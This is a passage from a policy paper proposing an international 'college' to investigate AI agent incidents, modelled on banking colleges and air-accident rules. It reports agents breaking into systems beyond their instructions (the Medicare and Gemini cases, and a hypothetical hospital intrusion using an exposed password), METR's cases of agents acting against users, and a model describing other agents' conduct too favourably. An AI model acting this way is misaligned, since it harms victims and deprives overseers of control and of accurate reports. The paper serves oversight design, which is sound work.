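The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science connects government bodies that test AI models. The Paris Declaration mentions it as a way to make test results easier to compare across countries. The network started in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). Its founding members came from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It therefore includes the United States, which the Paris Declaration does not, but China was not a founding member.

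In a joint test, several institutes run the same tasks on the same models and compare what they find. A 2025 exercise examined AI agents, including whether they leaked sensitive information, helped with fraud or could carry out cyberattacks. Its main aim was to improve methods for testing agents, because a small change in an agent's tools or instructions can change the result.

The members call themselves "technical organisations" in their founding statement, and most of them have no regulatory powers. They usually test a company's unreleased model with the company's agreement. If the company refuses, they cannot demand its logs, question its engineers or fine it. Their tests can show that a model is able to break into a server, but finding out which agent broke into a particular server in June, or when the developer's staff learned of it, takes an investigation.

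The European Commission is the exception because its AI Office has powers under the AI Act, but other members of the network cannot use them.

Membership in the network does not seem to bring early warning either. Australia was a founding member, but its AI Safety Institute heard about the Medicare breach only after OpenAI had emailed another agency. The network would help an investigation mainly through its people, who know how to run advanced models under controlled conditions.

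### What each arrangement adds to an investigation

The three arrangements cover different parts of the six steps from first notice to making the developer pay or fix the fault.

| Step | Paris Declaration | US–China channel | Testing network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Encouraged, with no deadline | Planned between the two governments | None |
| Preserving records | None | None | None |
| Access to evidence | None | None | Only what a developer offers |
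| Analysis | Shared test methods | None | Skilled staff and shared test methods |
| Findings | Published test results | None | Test results, but no ruling on fault |
| Payment or repair | Developers promise a way to shut models down | None | None |

Being notified of an incident can still help with the later steps. If OpenAI had told Australia in August about the Medicare breach, Australian police could have asked then for the records to be preserved under the Budapest Convention. China is not a party to that convention, so an alert through the new channel would not allow the same kind of request under it.

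### The dispute over mandatory reporting

Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script*, an article for the Washington think tank the Center for European Policy Analysis, that companies mostly decide for themselves what to report, when and to whom. They cite OpenAI's month of silence about the Medicare breach and Google's wait of nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. Google told the public only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. These delays are the best argument for a legal duty to report, which OpenAI has said it would support.

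The Trump administration has so far preferred voluntary commitments. In September OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to four layers of controls and audits. Two of the signatories, Google and Meta, stayed out of the Paris Declaration. Voluntary reporting has also produced some results, such as Anthropic's account of its models' break-ins.

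Tan Kiat How, a Singaporean minister, argued in September that countries should agree on incident reporting and keep communication open "even when competition is intense", but that they did not all have to regulate AI in the same way (Lee 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*). Singapore had just joined more than 20 countries in backing a call that the leaders of Finland and Norway launched at the United Nations for control of the most advanced models.

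A legal duty to report achieves little if it defines incidents too narrowly. California already requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. From the start of 2027, New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours. But all three states use essentially the same narrow definition, and Fischer and Presta find that no breakout so far has clearly met it. If the Medicare breach had qualified in California, OpenAI would have had to report it by 27 August, two weeks before it emailed Australia. Even then, the report would have gone to a Californian agency, not to Australia.

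The declaration, by contrast, covers early signs of harm but requires nobody to report them. The evidence favours a legal duty to report, with a definition closer to the declaration's, because OpenAI and Google could have reported promptly and did not. Such a duty could produce many trivial reports, which small regulators would struggle to sort. Governments could reduce that burden by requiring a full report only when an agent has entered a system without permission, whether or not it caused damage. The duty would have to be in national or EU law, since only those can bind a company, but the agreement to pass reports abroad could be voluntary, like the securities regulators' memorandum.

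## How the cases compare and what a college for agent incidents would need

Six existing arrangements let authorities in different countries work on the same company or the same case. They differ most in whether anyone can force the company to produce its records and how long that takes.

| Arrangement | Legal basis | Who leads | Power to compel evidence | Time taken | How disagreement ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
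| Banking college | Non-binding Basel principles and memoranda; binding law in the EU | Home authority | None of its own; members use national powers | Permanent group; four months for an EU joint decision | Each authority decides for itself, or the EBA rules in the EU |
| ECB supervision | EU regulation | ECB | Documents and inspections in 21 countries | Permanent teams; yearly review | Majority vote that binds everyone |
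| GDPR one-stop-shop | EU regulation | Authority of the company's main EU establishment | The lead authority's national powers | More than two and a half years for WhatsApp | Board vote that binds the lead authority |
| Mutual legal assistance | Treaties | Requesting state runs the case; requested state collects | Court order where the records are, in criminal cases | About 10 months | Requested state can refuse |
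| Joint privacy inquiries | National privacy laws and memoranda | Shared | None abroad | One year for 23andMe, three for ChatGPT | Each authority reaches its own conclusion |
| AI Office | EU AI Act | AI Office | Can demand records and fine a refusal; no inspections in the US | No finished case | National authorities can request action but not force a vote |

A vote can bind a reluctant authority in the ECB's system, in the one-stop-shop and, when a member refers a dispute to the EBA, in an EU banking college. All three depend on EU law. Nothing similar connects Europe with the United States, Australia or Singapore, so a college that included them would have to work without binding votes.

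Mutual legal assistance is the only arrangement of the six in which a court can order an American company to produce records it holds in California. But it requires a suspected crime, and the developer may have deleted the records long before the order arrives. The AI Office can request records without a suspected crime or a court order, but it relies on the threat of a fine. Its requests to OpenAI and Anthropic over the agent incidents became public in October 2026, and it was still assessing the replies in early December, as Stanciuc reported.

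These times come from very different cases, so they do not support a strict ranking. WhatsApp contested every stage, and 23andMe was short of staff and then bankrupt. Still, as far as is publicly known, no regulator outside the United States obtained a full agent transcript through any of these routes in 2026.

### Proposals for AI colleges

Competition officials have already suggested borrowing the banking college. On 1 April 2025 Olivier Guersent, then the European Commission's top competition official, told a conference in Washington that antitrust enforcers should learn from the way financial regulators pool their resources. He had run the Commission's financial regulation department from 2014 to 2019. He said that something like a college chaired by the home supervisor would avoid "30 cases around the world" that were in a sense the same case against the same company. *EU's Guersent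 says 'colleges' of antitrust enforcers would focus global enforcement* (Hirst, 2025) reported that he considered AI particularly suitable for this approach. Guersent also said that Benoît Coeuré, the head of the French competition authority and a former ECB official, had proposed the same idea.

Guersent wanted fewer duplicate cases, and agent incidents also produce duplicates. But competition cases rely largely on contracts and emails that a company keeps for years, while the evidence of an agent incident may disappear within weeks. A group that only coordinates its members' cases would not solve the main problem, which is preserving that evidence.

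Borgogno and Perrazzelli propose building AI supervision from the bottom up. National supervisors of finance, competition, data protection, intellectual property and telecommunications would first coordinate at home, then share expertise, data and tools with their counterparts abroad. The plan needs no treaty, which is sensible because a treaty is unlikely soon. It covers services built on large language models, and it would help regulators train people who can read an agent's logs, though it would not give regulators a right to obtain them.

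In *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes*, Bayer (2025) calls for a new EU-led organisation to prevent catastrophes from autonomous AI and from the deliberate misuse of the most advanced systems. Its mission would probably not cover a breach as small as the one at the Australian Medicare portal.

*Physical AI* (2026), an overview of AI that acts in the physical world, makes a more modest proposal, under which countries would keep their own laws but make their safety evidence and investigation procedures compatible. Investigators could then connect an event with the organisations responsible for the model, the hardware, the integration and any later changes. Agents need the same kind of tracing, because different companies often supply the model, the software around it and the servers.

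None of these proposals explains how a regulator abroad would get an agent's records in the first days after an incident. Air accident investigators have had rules for a similar problem since 1951.

### Air accident investigation

When an airliner from one country crashes in another, several states have a claim to investigate. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, sets out each state's role. The current text is *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2024), from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation.

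The state where the accident happened runs the investigation, though it can delegate it to another state. It must quickly notify the state that registered the aircraft, the state that oversees its operator, and the states where its designer and manufacturer are based, even if it does not yet have all the details. Each of these states may send an accredited representative, who can bring advisers proposed by the airline or the manufacturer. The representatives can examine the wreckage, see all relevant evidence as soon as possible, take part in reading the flight recorders and join the discussions about causes. The AAIB, Britain's air accident investigator, takes part in overseas investigations under these rules. A state whose citizens died can send an expert to the scene, but the expert sees only the facts that the lead state has approved for release.

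Another rule closely fits the Medicare case. If the state where a serious incident happened does not know about it, the state of registry or the state of the operator must tell it. Under such a rule, the American government would have had to pass on what it knew about the breach, but it would first have needed a way to learn of the breach from OpenAI.

The only purpose of an Annex 13 investigation is to prevent other accidents. The investigating body must be independent of the aviation regulator, and its work must stay separate from any proceedings about blame or liability. It may not release witness statements or cockpit voice recordings for other purposes unless a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the harm to future investigations. Without this protection, people may stop talking to investigators for fear that their words will be used against them. Prosecutors can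 still bring a case with their own experts. After flight MH17 was shot down, the Dutch Safety Board investigated the causes while the joint investigation team worked on the criminal case.

For accidents that attract wide public attention, ICAO recommends a preliminary report within 30 days. The lead state must publish the final report within 12 months if it can, and otherwise an interim statement on each anniversary. Before the final report is published, the other states have 30 days to comment on the draft, or 60 if they ask for more time. If the lead state does not accept a technical comment, the other state can have it attached to the report so the public can read both views. This depends on the lead state following the rule. In December 2022, American investigators published their own comments on a Boeing 737 MAX crash, saying Ethiopia's final report had left them out.

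According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI models while they are in use, Chatzipanagiotis argues that the EU AI Act's incident reporting should adopt two of these principles, by separating reporting from liability and having independent authorities investigate. This would make companies more willing to report, though victims and regulators would still need another way to establish fault.

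Aircraft wreckage is normally in the country where the crash happened, so investigators there control it from the first day. After an agent incident, the victim has some server logs, but the developer holds the nearest equivalent of the flight recorder. Annex 13 also covers aircraft that land outside the country where a serious incident occurred. The state of registry or of the operator must then provide the recorder data if the investigating state asks for it. This rule is a better model for agent incidents than the rules for a crash, but it requires governments to accept a duty to collect evidence from their own companies.

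### Eight choices for a college

A banking college can choose its members in advance because a bank's branches and subsidiaries are known. Nobody could have predicted in May 2026 that OpenAI's agents would break into an Australian statistics portal. A college for agent incidents would therefore need a permanent core for each large developer, made up of the home authority and the regulators of its main markets. The countries of the deployer, the servers and the victim would join by right for a particular incident. Each country would need a contact point, staffed at all hours, that can reach its police, privacy regulator and cybersecurity agency.

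The college's workload would depend on its trigger. Requiring serious harm would exclude most of the incidents of 2026, while covering all misbehaviour would bring in more reports than the college could handle. A METR report in May documented 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder. Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* mentions one estimate of tens of thousands of incidents.

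*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) draws on finance and aviation. EU rules for financial firms can count related technical failures as one incident when they share a root cause. Aviation authorities investigate serious incidents, such as near misses, which differ from accidents only in their result. Developers could notify the college whenever an agent enters a system in another country without permission. The members would open a joint investigation if the agent took credentials or altered data, or if several small intrusions seemed to have the same cause.

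Preservation should start automatically with the notice, because a vote would take too long. The freeze should cover the activity logs, system documentation and tool information that Ezell and colleagues want developers and deployers to keep, along with messages between agents and a working copy of the model. The 60-day minimum in the Budapest Convention is too short for an investigation that may last a year, so the freeze should last until the final report. This would reduce customers' privacy, because a lot of their data would be stored for longer than usual, but nobody would need to read the data until the members had agreed on a search.

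Custody is harder because the records are large and sensitive. Giving every member a full copy would increase the risk of a leak, which could expose trade secrets and working attack methods. If the developer kept the only copy, investigators would have to trust it not to alter the records. The home authority could hold a sealed copy and let other members search it in a secure room or through a secure connection. Government testing institutes could help with the analysis, as they already know how to run advanced models. They should avoid relying mainly on the developer's own model to read the records, since OpenAI's model described the Hugging Face agents' behaviour too favourably.

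Members would also need to agree in advance on what they may disclose. Annex 13 forbids participating states from revealing an investigation's progress or findings without the lead state's consent. A college could adopt that rule with an exception for facts that a victim needs to close a security hole. Victims should get those facts at once. The college should also set a date for a public report, or the secrecy could last indefinitely.

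If the college gave prosecutors everything it collected, engineers would speak only through lawyers, but withholding everything would deprive the police of evidence. Aviation offers a reasonable compromise, in which requests for records go to their original source where possible. The police could then seek the logs from the developer under their own powers, while interviews and the investigators' analysis would stay protected. Agent cases may seldom lead to prosecution. Fischer and Presta point out that the main American hacking law requires proof of intentional access, which is hard to establish when an AI system acted by itself.

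The victim's country could lead the inquiry into an incident, and the college's members would try to agree on one account of what happened, with any disagreements attached, as in aviation investigations. Each authority would then apply its own law, as the four Canadian privacy offices did in the ChatGPT case. Any two members should also be able to add a question to the inquiry. Otherwise the developer's home authority could protect it by leaving out questions about its safeguards, just as OpenAI left its safeguards out of the outside review when it set the terms.

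The last choice is what happens to the findings. The college itself could only make recommendations, which in aviation require a reply within 90 days. The home authority could order the developer to fix the model, and the other members could fine the developer or restrict its sales in their own countries. The threat would be stronger if several members with large markets set the same condition on the same day. National courts would still decide compensation for the victim.

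### A hypothetical case

In a hypothetical case, a German insurer uses an agent built by an American developer and running on rented servers in Singapore to compare hospital waiting times. The agent cannot find figures for a hospital in Queensland, so it uses an exposed password to enter the hospital's booking system. It copies 4,000 patients' appointments and corrupts the calendar.

Hospital staff notice the attack on day 0. To give the existing arrangements their best chance, we assume that by day 2 the police have traced the attack through the Singaporean hosting company to the insurer, and the insurer has named the developer. For the first two rows of the table, we also assume that a banking college and a supervisor like the ECB have the powers over AI companies that they now have over banks. The other rows follow current law. All entries are estimates based on how long real cases took.

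| Arrangement | Day 2 | Day 30 | Day 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking-style college | A call to the home authority | Whatever the home authority shares | A common assessment, without logs unless a member can compel them |
| ECB-style supervisor | Inspectors at the German insurer | The insurer's instructions and the agent's outputs | A binding decision on the insurer, but nothing compelled from California |
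| GDPR | Perhaps a breach notice from the insurer | The insurer's first answers to its German regulator | Probably no decision |
| Legal assistance | A freeze on the developer's records | The account holder's name, and perhaps the prompts | Probably the logs |
| Joint privacy inquiry | Nothing | Informal contact between regulators | An inquiry about two months old |
| AI Office | Nothing | At best an incident report | Replies to its questions |
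| College for agent incidents | Notice and a freeze in all four countries | Shared access to the records and a preliminary report | A nearly final report and a tested repair |

The one-stop-shop may not apply, since the victims are Australian and the incident may not affect any other EU country. A German regulator would then handle the case alone, and the GDPR would give the Australians no vote. The estimate for the joint privacy inquiry comes from the 23andMe case, in which the British and Canadian regulators announced their joint investigation about eight months after the company reported the breach to Britain. The AI Office could share what it learned with Australia only under a confidentiality agreement.

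In this example, the police are better placed than the regulators to get evidence. Because a customer was running the agent, Australia's CLOUD Act agreement probably lets its police order the prompts and outputs directly from the developer. They could lose this advantage later. The intrusion looks like ordinary hacking on day 2, but once investigators see signs in the logs that nobody told the agent to break in, there may be no crime to name in a formal request.

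A college for agent incidents would make the biggest difference in the first month. By day 300, mutual legal assistance might deliver much of the same evidence, if the developer had kept it, but only to the police. With the college, regulators in all four countries could compare the developer's transcript with the insurer's instructions, the hosting company's traffic logs and the hospital's server records. If an entry appeared in one set but not another, they would know something was missing or false.

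The college's timetable is ambitious. OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July 2026. According to Dempsey, 15 state attorneys general asked it to preserve records on 3 August, Alabama issued a subpoena on 20 August, and California followed on 30 September. The first legal demand therefore came 30 days after the disclosure, even though it came from authorities in the developer's own country. The Decoder notes that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. A preliminary report after 30 days could probably identify the model, its instructions and the systems it entered, but not why its training had produced that behaviour.

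All of this assumes an American authority can order the freeze and pass on the records. Without such an authority, the members would have only the insurer's records, the server logs from Singapore and Queensland, and whatever the developer volunteered.

### Objections

No American federal agency clearly has that power. The Federal Trade Commission comes closest, but it is unclear how far its remit covers such incidents, and its power to help foreign agencies may lapse in 2027. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, November 2026) describes a proposal in Congress that might fill part of the gap. A college without an effective home authority would repeat the weakness of the BCCI college, in which nobody was responsible for the whole bank.

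Host authorities could start by signing an agreement with the developers. OpenAI and Anthropic would promise to preserve records and admit investigators, and in return the hosts would send one set of questions. Companies that already face several inquiries have a reason to accept. They could also withdraw when the questions became uncomfortable, so such an agreement is a reasonable first step but a poor substitute for American legislation.

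Guersent expected resistance over sovereignty because he was proposing to merge many countries' concerns into one case. A college for agent incidents would ask for less, because its members would share evidence and an account of the facts while each kept its own law and penalties, much as *Physical AI* recommends. Governments would still have to show foreign officials records obtained under their own powers. Securities regulators in about 130 jurisdictions already do this, so the obstacle can be overcome.

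Even if the AI Act is sufficient for the EU, it is of little use to a hospital in Queensland, so a college could still be needed. European officials might question that need. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that the EU considers its existing tools sufficient, while legal experts question how far they extend.

State secrets would limit some investigations. The victim's logs might come from an intelligence agency, or a transcript might describe how to break into a government network. The Chicago Convention avoids much of this problem by covering only civil aircraft, but AI developers sell the same models to armies and insurers. Members should be able to withhold material for security reasons if they tell the others they have done so. Some governments would abuse this, but the others would at least know the account was incomplete.

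The home country may also protect its own company. American officials want American AI companies to succeed, and the Bank of England withheld information about BCCI from the Federal Reserve to protect a rescue plan. Letting the victim's country lead the investigation and publishing dissenting comments would reduce this risk. Neither would help if the home authority never collected the damaging records, so the other members need the right to check the developer's records against the victim's. The victim's country, in turn, may want to blame a foreign company for its own poor security.

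China would probably not join at first. Its absence would matter little for incidents involving American developers, unless the victim or the servers were in China, but it would matter a great deal for Chinese agents, especially those built on open-weight models, whose developers may hold no records. Investigators of incidents involving open-weight models would depend on the deployer and the hosting company wherever the model came from, so a college that included the main hosting countries could still collect evidence. In the meantime, the notification channel that Washington and Beijing have agreed to set up could carry a warning, but China would have no duty to preserve or share anything.
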